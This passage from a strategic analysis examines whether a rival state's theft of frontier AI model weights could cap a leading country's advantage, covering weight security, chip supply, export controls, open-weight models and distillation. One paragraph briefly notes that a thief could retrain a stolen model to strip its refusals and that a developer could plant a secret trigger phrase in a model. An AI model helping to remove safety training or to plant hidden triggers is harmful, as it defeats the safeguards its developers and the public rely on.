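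Brundage acknowledged this gap. He wrote that, according to many experts, weight protection would depend on confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data secret even during processing, but the versions then available could not handle models of commercial size. The gap had not closed by 2026. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights, which someone still has to design and build, ranked eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services, as it discloses, but their commercial interest hardly explains why the module does not exist.

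The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Ladish thinks companies are failing to secure their weights, but he also calls weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it needs no new basic science. Both he and Brundage want governments to help pay for it. It is unclear whether the protection will be ready before the model whose theft would matter. Ladish said RAND had suggested that the research needed for the fifth security level might take as long as five years, and he guessed that reaching that level could take about a third of an AI company's budget. In May 2025 Thiergart's group hoped to make the fifth level possible within three years, though she thought the industry needed it in one or two. She was also unsure whether a laboratory could keep running models for customers at that level.

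For a model that Leader finishes in the next year or so, these estimates support the pessimists, and a theft lag of a few months is plausible if Rival gives the task top priority. For a model several years away, S could be seven months or more. Analysts should therefore estimate S for a particular model and date instead of treating theft as a permanent feature of AI.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

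S starts when Leader completes a model, which may be long before anyone outside hears of it. Laboratories also train models they never release. Anthropic told Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models internally, and that the stronger "Model 2" was one of these.

Suppose Leader keeps its new model inside the laboratory for six months before releasing it, and Rival can steal only the released version. If Rival gets the weights three months after release, S is nine months and S + A is eleven, so theft does not cap the lead, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that Rival took only three months to steal the model. If Rival instead steals the internal copy three months after completion, S is three months and the effective lead is five months, as in the base case.

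An internal model may be easier to guard than a released one because fewer people use it. A laboratory can restrict access and let much less data leave its systems than a public service with millions of customers would need. Yet companies' policies often neglect internal models, even though a company could use its most capable model for months without selling it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that states have strong incentives to steal internal models and that Chinese cyber operations are becoming more common and more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes OpenAI's safety framework as an apparent exception among company policies because it accepts that internal models may need extra protection. The article recommends that internal models everywhere have defences roughly good enough to stop RAND's fourth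 class of attacker. On the estimates above, the leading laboratories do not yet meet that standard.

Secrecy about internal models also affects S, because Rival cannot send anyone to look for a model it does not know exists. Rival may then think it is five months behind when the real gap is much larger.

### One theft or standing access

After stealing one model, Rival still has to steal or build the next one. Suppose Leader completes a new model every six months, and Rival, working alone, would match each one twelve months later. The table shows the month in which Rival fields a model equal to each of Leader's. The third column assumes that Rival steals the first model but loses access to later ones, and that the stolen model does not speed up Rival's own research.

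| Leader's model | Leader completes it | Rival's equal, after one theft | Rival's equal, with standing access | Rival's equal, with no theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 5 | Month 12 |
| Second | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 11 | Month 18 |
| Third | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 17 | Month 24 |

If the rival has standing access, the gap stays at S + A, or five months. If the rival steals only once, Leader has the second model to itself for twelve months, three more than it needs.

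The stolen model would probably help Rival's research somewhat. Leader's lead on the second model becomes decisive in month 15, so the stolen model has to save Rival more than three months of work to preserve the cap. If Rival could build on the stolen model as effectively as on one of its own and complete the next step in six months, it would match the second model in month 11, the same month as with standing access. That assumption is generous to Rival unless the stolen model can do much of the research itself.

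RAND found that state intrusions typically last for years, which suggests that standing access is realistic. But each use of that access carries some risk. Ladish notes that when a state exploits a secret flaw in its target's software, the target may notice and repair the flaw, and the state may have to spend millions of dollars to find another. Access can also end by accident when the laboratory changes its systems. If Leader moves its next model to an isolated cluster, an agent who could copy the last one may be unable to reach the new one, even if Leader never suspected the agent.

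Standing access also gives Rival a reason to use stolen models cautiously. Running one openly would bring an immediate benefit but might reveal the leak and end Rival's access to later models. Rival could avoid this risk by limiting the model to a few secret projects, but it would then use the model less than its chips allow. If Rival wants to keep up for years, it may therefore be slower to exploit each theft.

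### Actual and expected theft

A security grade is evidence about actual theft, but before a theft happens, Rival can be reassured only by expecting one. Its expectations depend on what its spies report, how far its government trusts those reports, and what it hears about Leader's defences. A news story about weak laboratory security may reassure Rival, and an announcement of isolated computing clusters may alarm it, whether or not either has much effect on the real chance of theft.

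Rival knows more than the public about its own past thefts, so it can be more confident than outside analysts that it will obtain the weights. But intelligence services guard such successes closely, and the officials who weigh a strike may not know about them. Even a fully informed government has to predict whether its access will last. Suppose Rival's spies can copy anything in Leader's laboratory today, Leader will complete its new model in six months, and the spies will need three more months to get the weights out. If Leader has a 10 per cent chance of closing the access in any given month, the access has about a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of lasting all nine months. Rival's total chance of success is higher, because it may find another way in. But if its leaders assume that their present access guarantees them the next model, they will worry less than they should. If they then lose that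 access shortly before Leader finishes, they will have only a few months to decide what to do.

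## Estimating how fast a thief could use a stolen model

In the base case, the absorption time, A, is two months, and the cap condition fails once A reaches six months. The rival can do some of the necessary work before the theft, so the estimate of A depends heavily on what the rival already has.

### Turning a file into a working system

Rival needs chips with enough memory to hold the model. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes. The Ascend 950DT, which the Chinese company Huawei is introducing in late 2026, has 144 gigabytes of memory, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. Rival would need at least 14 of these chips to hold the weights, plus some memory for the text the model is working on. Almost any state could assemble that many, but the number of tasks a cluster can handle at once grows with its number of chips, and a cluster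 this small can handle only so many. Below, a "copy" means one AI worker busy with one task.

Rival also needs software that divides the model among the chips and keeps them supplied with data. If it has the same kind of chips as Leader, it may be able to steal Leader's software or use freely available tools. Otherwise its engineers have to adapt the model to different hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Rival would have to adapt a secretly stolen model without the published code and many outside engineers available for popular open models. A state whose companies already run large models on domestic chips could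 probably get the model running in weeks, while one without that experience might take many months.

Poorly tuned software also reduces the output of chips. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI tested its estimates with the Chinese model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivered only about half the output Epoch had calculated. A thief working secretly with unfamiliar software might do worse.

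Next, Rival has to adapt the model. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and Banerjee notes that a thief could remove these restrictions with further training. He also suggests that a developer could plant a secret phrase that makes the model reveal whose it is. Rival's armed forces would want to look for such hidden behaviour before connecting the model to their networks, but they could not be sure of finding it.

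The last step is to give the model useful work. Researchers who already use AI to write code could switch to the stolen model almost immediately. Hackers would have to connect it to their tools and choose targets. The armed forces would probably take longest, because they would need to give the model secret data, retrain staff and change their procedures. They would also need time to build any hardware the model designs, such as a better drone.

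A rival can practice most of this with its own models, so if it prepares well it might finish in a month or two, but practice would not give it more chips.

### Why chips matter most

Suppose Leader can run 10,000 copies of its new model. If Rival steals the model and has one fifth as many chips of the same quality, it can run about 2,000 copies, so it gets less output from the same model.

Rival's chips are also in use when the weights arrive. Companies are using them to train other models and serve customers, and some belong to the armed forces. Suppose Rival can free enough chips to run 500 copies immediately and another 250 each month, while its engineers need one month to prepare the software and adapt the model. Its absorption time then depends on how many copies it needs.

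| Copies Rival needs | Absorption time (A) | Month Rival is ready (S + A) | Does the cap condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 month | 4 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 2 months | 5 | Yes |
| 1,750 | 5 months | 8 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 6 months | 9 | No |
| 2,500 | Until Rival gets more chips | Unknown | Probably not |

In the base case, Rival needs half its chips. If it needs all of them, theft no longer caps the lead, even though Rival got the weights on time and its engineers did their job well.

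Counting chips can make a thief look stronger than it is. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports Epoch AI's estimate that one GB300 can do as much work as eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips when running agents on long tasks. If Leader had GB300s and Rival had a fifth as many chips, all H200s, Rival would have one fortieth of Leader's capacity and could run only 250 copies. The gap would look much smaller if we compared only peak arithmetic speed, because running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data.

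### American and Chinese computing power

China has less computing power relative to the United States than Rival has relative to Leader. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China made itself. China therefore added about one seventh as much as the United States. The gap also seems to be widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch's data, puts the American share at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026.

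Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary with what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but this left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total.

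These figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million that year, divided about evenly between research and serving customers. China would therefore have had to take over more than 40 per cent of its national stock to match OpenAI's research capacity. A determined government could order this, but it would have to take the chips from its own AI companies and run the model across many scattered data centres.

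Building new capacity after a theft would take too long to bring A under six months. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that earlier buildings there took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. An analyst testing whether A is that short should therefore count only the chips Rival already has and those about to arrive.

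China's chip industry is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. The main obstacle is that China makes little high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory that year would raise Huawei's share to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

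### Export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but its policy shifted several times in the year to November 2026. In January it began to consider sales of the H200 case by case, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). It limited shipments to China and Macau to half the number that went to American customers. It still barred sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* explains.

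Beijing also held back H200 imports, because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, but did not say why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

Chinese companies could still rent American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to sell computing power to customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, released a rule against this practice on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced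 chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, and adds that operators already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

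The limit on rented chips would not stop a thief with modest needs. An H200 has about as much memory as an Ascend 950DT, so 750 of them could hold about 50 copies of the two-terabyte model, and each copy could work on several tasks at once. But a government would probably hesitate to put stolen weights on a foreign company's machines, where the operator might notice them. The limit may hinder a thief more through its effect on chips inside China. Companies that lose their rented chips will want more of those, so the government will find it harder to take them for a secret project.

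How well the controls work is uncertain. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares two sets of customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but customs records can disagree for other reasons. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that the developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

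The controls could also change faster than anyone can build a chip factory. On paper, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal about two thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026, and Beijing could admit them at any time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200s in one year, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Such a decision would shorten A for every theft after the chips arrived.

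### Uses that need few chips and uses that need many

A few dozen weapons designers could use a stolen model running on a small cluster. Hackers searching one government network for flaws might need a hundred copies for a few weeks. Rival has enough chips for both from the first month. These uses can do great harm, but most leave the balance between nuclear-armed states roughly unchanged. Rival could already threaten Leader's cities, and better access to one network would not change that.

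Automating AI research takes many more chips, because each copy of the model has to read, write code and plan experiments for months, and the experiments need chips too. Rival has far fewer chips for running copies and for experiments. If research speed rose in proportion to the number of copies, a programme that took Leader six months would take Rival 30 months.

The gap may be smaller, because extra researchers get in one another's way and repeat one another's work. If research speed rises only with the square root of the number of copies, a state with a fifth as many copies would work at about 45 per cent of Leader's speed (√0.2 ≈ 0.45) and take about 13 months to finish the six-month programme. Nobody knows the true relationship for AI researchers, and a shortage of chips for experiments could make Rival slower than in either calculation.

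How many copies Rival needs therefore depends on how Leader might gain a decisive advantage. If Rival mainly fears a cyberattack on the computers that control its nuclear weapons, it needs enough copies to find and repair the flaws that Leader's model would find. That job is large but limited, and a few hundred copies might be enough. Rival cannot be sure, because missing even one serious flaw could let an attack succeed.

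If Rival fears a long series of inventions, such as ways to track submarines and intercept missiles, it may have to match much of Leader's research effort. With a fifth of the chips it might never do so, and in that case A would have no upper limit. But Rival might be able to protect itself without matching every invention, for instance by building more missiles or hiding them better, and a small amount of well-chosen research could help. An estimate of how long absorption takes should therefore depend on what Rival needs the model for.

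### The stolen model as a research tool

A stolen model can also help Rival build the next one, which shortens Rival's independent lag, L. The effect depends on how much the model speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines a model that makes its developer's research five times faster. A thief could use it the same way, and he thinks this would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader. He adds that the thief might also extract research secrets by questioning the model, if the developer had trained it on internal documents.

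In the base case, Rival starts using the stolen first model in month 5. Suppose Leader finishes its second model in month 6, and Rival would match it in month 18 without help. In month 5, Rival would therefore have 13 months of work left. If the stolen model doubles the speed of that work, Rival finishes in 6.5 months and matches the second model in month 11.5. Leader's lead on that model is 5.5 months instead of 12, so the cap condition holds even though Rival stole only the first model.

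A much smaller gain would be enough for Rival to match the second model before month 15, when Leader's lead becomes decisive. Rival needs to work just over 1.3 times as fast.

Leader can use the first model too, and it has more copies and a five-month head start. If the model doubles Leader's research speed from month 0, Leader finishes its second model in month 3 instead of month 6. If Rival's speed also doubles, Rival still matches the second model in month 11.5, but Leader's lead is now 8.5 months, which barely satisfies the cap condition. If Rival speeds up only 1.3 times because it has fewer chips, it catches up in month 15. That leaves Leader a 12-month lead, which is shorter than the 15 months it would have had without the theft but too long to meet the cap condition.

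A research model is therefore both the most valuable kind to steal and the kind that depends most on chips. Rival's estimate of the next L should include its own speed-up and Leader's, because leaving out either could badly mislead Rival.

### Spreading AI through an economy

So far, this section has assumed that A ends once Rival has enough copies at work in a few important places. Some analysts think that national power will depend more on how widely a country uses AI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that American national security circles are preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence, with one country crossing a clear finish line within a few years. Its author instead expects a "diffusion marathon", in which the United States needs a national strategy for spreading AI. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that AI might spread gradually,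 as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. In that case, they expect other states could keep rough military parity by developing and spreading it themselves.

On this view, absorption takes years because factories have to buy equipment, offices have to reorganise, and armed forces have to train people and replace weapons. If a thief needed all this before its stolen model mattered, its A would be far above six months.

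But the same slow process would also delay Leader. Suppose Leader needs two years to spread its model widely enough to gain a decisive advantage. An analyst who counts those two years in A but leaves D at nine months will wrongly conclude that Rival is in immediate danger. D has to rise too, because Leader's model cannot be decisive before Leader has spread it that widely.

The contest then depends mainly on how fast each country spreads AI. If Rival steals the model in month 3 and, like Leader, needs two years to spread it, Rival finishes in month 27, three months after Leader. If Rival needs four years, it finishes in month 51, 27 months after Leader. Without theft, Rival would have its own equal model in month 12 and finish in month 60, so theft would close only nine months of a 36-month gap.

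Wide use could also expose the theft, so Rival might have to rely on its own models in most of the economy. In that case, the quality of its AI industry would matter more in a marathon than how quickly it could absorb one stolen model.

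## When one country's AI industry is open and the other's is closed

In the base case, Rival has to steal Leader's weights, but if Leader's companies publish them, Rival can download them. When only one country's companies publish their weights, that country loses its lead much faster. This asymmetry matters in late 2026 because Chinese companies have published many of their best models, while the leading American companies have kept theirs closed.

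### An open Leader and a closed one

The base-case Leader is closed, and its lead lasts five months. If Leader publishes the weights on the day it completes the model, S falls to zero and its lead lasts only the two months that Rival needs to absorb the model.

Absorption depends mainly on chips, so the table adds a Rival with many chips, which needs one month for absorption, and a Rival with few chips, which needs six.

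| Rival's chips | Absorption time (A) | Closed Leader's effective lead | Open Leader's effective lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 1 month | 4 months | 1 month |
| As in the base case | 2 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Scarce | 6 months | 9 months | 6 months |

Publishing shortens Leader's lead over any given Rival by three months, but a difference in chips can matter more. An open Leader stays ahead for six months if Rival has few chips, while a closed Leader stays ahead for only four if Rival has plenty. A country that published everything and owned most of the world's chips could therefore stay ahead longer than a secretive country with few chips.

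In 2026 the closed country also has more chips, which widens the difference in how long each country's lead would last. The United States resembles a closed Leader whose Rival has few chips. That Leader's lead lasts nine months, just long enough to be decisive. If China took the lead and kept publishing, it would resemble an open Leader whose Rival has plenty of chips, and its lead would last only a month.

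An open Leader still decides when to publish. If its companies test a model for four months before publishing it, S is four months and the lead lasts six months, unless Rival's spies steal the model before then. Leader can also publish a weaker version and keep the stronger one, so the model Rival downloads is not as good as Leader's best.

### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

The strongest open models of 2026 are Chinese. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it drew in January 2025.

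American companies also publish some of their weaker models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, released GPT-5 without its weights. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The open model scored 141 and GPT-5 scored 150, so anyone who downloaded the open model was well behind OpenAI.

### What the four-month gap measures

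In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. The gap varies by date and task. An October 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was about three months. By October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best open model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

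These figures are backward-looking. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, so it was at least five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. The five-month gap doesn't measure how long Moonshot would need to match GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction with a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months before it, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

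Single comparisons are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6's score is 148 to 159. The low end is below the score of GPT-5, which was eight months old by then, and the high end is above that of GPT-5.5.

The gap is a poor estimate of the independent lag, L, because L counts only a country's own work. Chinese developers may also have learned from American models' answers, stolen research or published papers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by giving each route to a capability its own rate of success. If the routes are independent, the rates add up. Suppose Rival would need 12 months on average by its own research and 12 months on average by copying Leader's model through its answers. Pursuing both, it would need on average

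1 ÷ (1/12 + 1/12) = 6 months

An observer who saw only the six months might conclude that Rival's researchers were twice as fast as they are.

Release dates can mislead too. Suppose an American company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company finishes its equal one month before release. If the releases are four months apart, the models were finished six months apart. Benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It adds that outside companies hosting the Chinese models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on the private tests. If Epoch AI's index understated the gap as much as the public benchmarks do, the true gap would be nearly eight months instead of four.

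The gap does not measure the theft lag, S, either, because nobody in these comparisons obtains the closed model's weights. It also concerns leakage from closed models to open ones, whereas publishing weights spreads capabilities the other way. If Moonshot overtook OpenAI tomorrow and published its model, American companies could download it the same day, whether Moonshot had been four months behind or fourteen.

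The measured gap comes closest to the effective lead, E, because it counts the months until the trailing side has an equal model, however it gets one. Treated as E, a gap of four months, or even six or seven, is shorter than the nine months Leader needs in the example. But if American companies keep their models internal for three months and Chinese companies publish at once, a cyber gap of six to seven months becomes nine to ten, and the cap condition fails. E also includes the time Rival takes to start using the model at a scale that matters. For a country short of chips, the measured gap leaves out most of that time, because a developer needs only a few copies of a model to run a benchmark.

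### Distillation as a leak

American companies withhold their weights, so the best-documented leak from the United States to China is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI called it the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

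The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the American think tank SCSP, brings them together. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who allegedly used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over about six weeks. It attributes 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP stresses that nobody has independently verified these counts and that they cover different periods. It also describes relay services that hide who is sending the questions, but notes that their customers are not necessarily distilling anything.

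Chinese officials and commentators dispute how distillation is described more than whether it happens. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime who attributes the charges to American anxiety about losing technological hegemony. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator to explain how ordinary use of foreign models differs from organised collection of their answers.

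It is unclear how much capability Chinese developers gain through distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, since the official's view supports further restrictions and the other view protects the developers' reputation.

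The number of exchanges does not show how much China has gained from distillation, because a few thousand well-chosen answers may be worth more than millions of routine ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. SCSP acknowledges that benchmarks also do not separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

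Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If so, at least one well-informed executive thought the gain from distillation was substantial. But he made that judgement in 2023, and ByteDance differs from its competitors in too many ways for its later results to show how much distillation helped.

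In the formula, distillation shortens L but doesn't change S, because the student developer never gets the teacher's weights. Suppose Leader releases its model as soon as it is complete, and Rival can use the model's answers to finish the remaining work in two thirds of the time. Rival then needs eight months instead of 12, and the cap condition holds without any theft. If Leader instead keeps the model internal for six months, Rival does the first six months of work unaided and the other six in four months, so it catches up in month 10 and the condition fails. Distillation therefore helps least with models kept internal, which are the ones a rival would worry about most.

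Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely heavily on it could become dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A country in that position can stay a fairly constant distance behind, but it will have trouble keeping up if the leader stops releasing models.

Blocking distillation completely would be hard. Tom's Hardware reports that American companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but Chinese developers could still buy records of conversations from third parties.

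### Whether a leading country would keep publishing

Chinese companies began publishing their models when they were behind. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes openness as a strategy of fast followers, who gave up some revenue in return for trust and worldwide adoption. A company with the world's best model could attract customers without releasing the weights, and its government would have more reason to want them kept in the country. Estimating S near zero for a future Chinese lead therefore means assuming that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models after taking the lead, and that their government would keep allowing it.

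Beijing sent mixed signals in 2026. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and open source but also, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, for security and control. Earlier that month, officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

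On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. In ChinaTalk's reading, a model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

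By late October no released Chinese model had met the first test, since the largest training runs used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, had met the second. The third test matters most for the cap condition, because a Chinese model that gave China a lead would almost certainly meet it.

The draft is milder than those tests suggest. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that it would exempt models companies have already published, and that the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Foreign customers could still use restricted models online. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't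 killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models but is not doing so now.

Some companies already limit what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' offensive cyber abilities. There are good reasons for caution unrelated to national leads. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. But if a company publishes a version with weak cyber abilities and keeps a stronger one, its government may have a lead in the field its rivals fear most, even though the company looks open.

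Military systems are likely to stay closed even where the AI industry is open. China's draft export controls would ban exports of high-performance AI agents used in defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Armed forces can build such systems on a rival's published model without releasing anything in return. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that China's military used Meta's open models even though the licence forbade it.

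A country that stops publishing its models could catch its rival unprepared to steal them. Suppose Leader publishes its first model and withholds its second. Rival has relied on downloads and has no agents in Leader's companies, so it needs eight months to steal the second model and two to absorb it. It catches up in month 10, and the cap condition fails. Had Rival expected all along to need theft, it might have caught up in five months. As after a single theft, having the first model preserves the cap only if it saves Rival more than three months of research.

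### Which country one-way leakage would calm

Publishing models should reassure a trailing country more than expected theft does, as long as publication continues. The country's own engineers can download each new model and test it, so its leaders don't have to trust their spies' reports or guess whether a secret source will last the year.

In 2026, however, the United States is ahead and is also the country that can read its competitor's weights. Americans can examine China's best published models in detail, which should lower the risk that China overtakes them unnoticed. China knows American models mainly through their answers and knows even less about the ones that American companies keep internal. The trailing state has the motive for a preventive strike, and here it gets less reliable reassurance. The Straits Times reported in July that concern about American models such as Anthropic's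 Mythos had strengthened Beijing's wish to guard its own. That suggests closed American models cause some alarm in Beijing, but it is not evidence that anyone there is considering an attack.

China still has some reassurance, because distillation has helped its companies to some degree and its intelligence services may have stolen more than outsiders know. But American companies are trying to stop both distillation and theft. If the Chinese government believed Washington's claim that distillation was the main reason for China's progress, it would expect to fall further behind once those companies succeeded. It would worry less about losing access if it credited its own engineers.

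An open country that expected to lose its lead could worry about whether its rival's models would leak to it. Suppose Leader is open, Rival is closed, and Rival overtakes it. While Leader was ahead, its lead lasted two months. Rival's lead would last five months if Leader could steal on the base-case schedule, and 12 months if it could not. Leader has given away its own models but can't count on getting Rival's. It doesn't need to attack anyone to correct this, because it can stop publishing its models.

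That could alarm Rival in turn. When a company withholds a model, outsiders often can't tell whether it wants more revenue, fears misuse, is obeying its government or has built something decisive. If China's leading companies all stopped publishing within a few months, American officials would have to judge which explanation was right without the weights that had previously let them check.

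## Judging whether a short lead could still be decisive

In the base case, Leader needs a nine-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, and Rival's theft ends the lead after five months. Theft therefore prevents a decisive advantage only if the lead required, D, is longer than five months. Analysts can check their estimates of theft and absorption against security grades, chip counts and past breaches, but they have no comparable evidence for D, because no state has gained a decisive advantage through AI. They can still estimate D by working out what Leader would have to achieve and how long each step would take.

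### Leads that Leader can use before the theft matters

Suppose Rival is certain to have the weights in month 3 and to be running the model at scale in month 5. The table shows Rival's position then for different values of D.

| Decisive lead (D) | What Rival has in month D | Does the cap condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | No weights | No |
| 4 months | The weights, but too few working copies | No |
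| 5 months | An equal model, ready only that month | No |
| 9 months | An equal model, in use for four months | Yes |

If D is two months, Leader gains its advantage before Rival's spies deliver anything. Extra chips would not help Rival, because it would not yet have the model to run on them. If D is four months, Rival has the model but needs another month to put it to use. Extra chips matter in this case, because Rival would be ready in time if it could absorb the model in less than one month.

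In both cases the stolen model may give Rival little protection by month 5, because a Leader with a decisive advantage could order Rival to shut down its data centres. Rival has even less protection if Leader expects the theft and is tempted to act early.

### Turning months into capability

As the MAIM defender warned, a small gap in time can be a large gap in capability. A simple formula shows how large. If some measure of capability doubles every d months, a lead of E months contains E/d doublings, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

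2^(E/d)

If the doubling time d is four months, a five-month lead equals 1.25 doublings, or a factor of about 2.4. If d is one month, the same lead equals five doublings, or a factor of 32.

| Doubling time (d) | Leader's advantage if Rival steals the model (E = 5) | Leader's advantage without theft (E = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.4 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 5.7 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 32 times | 4,096 times |

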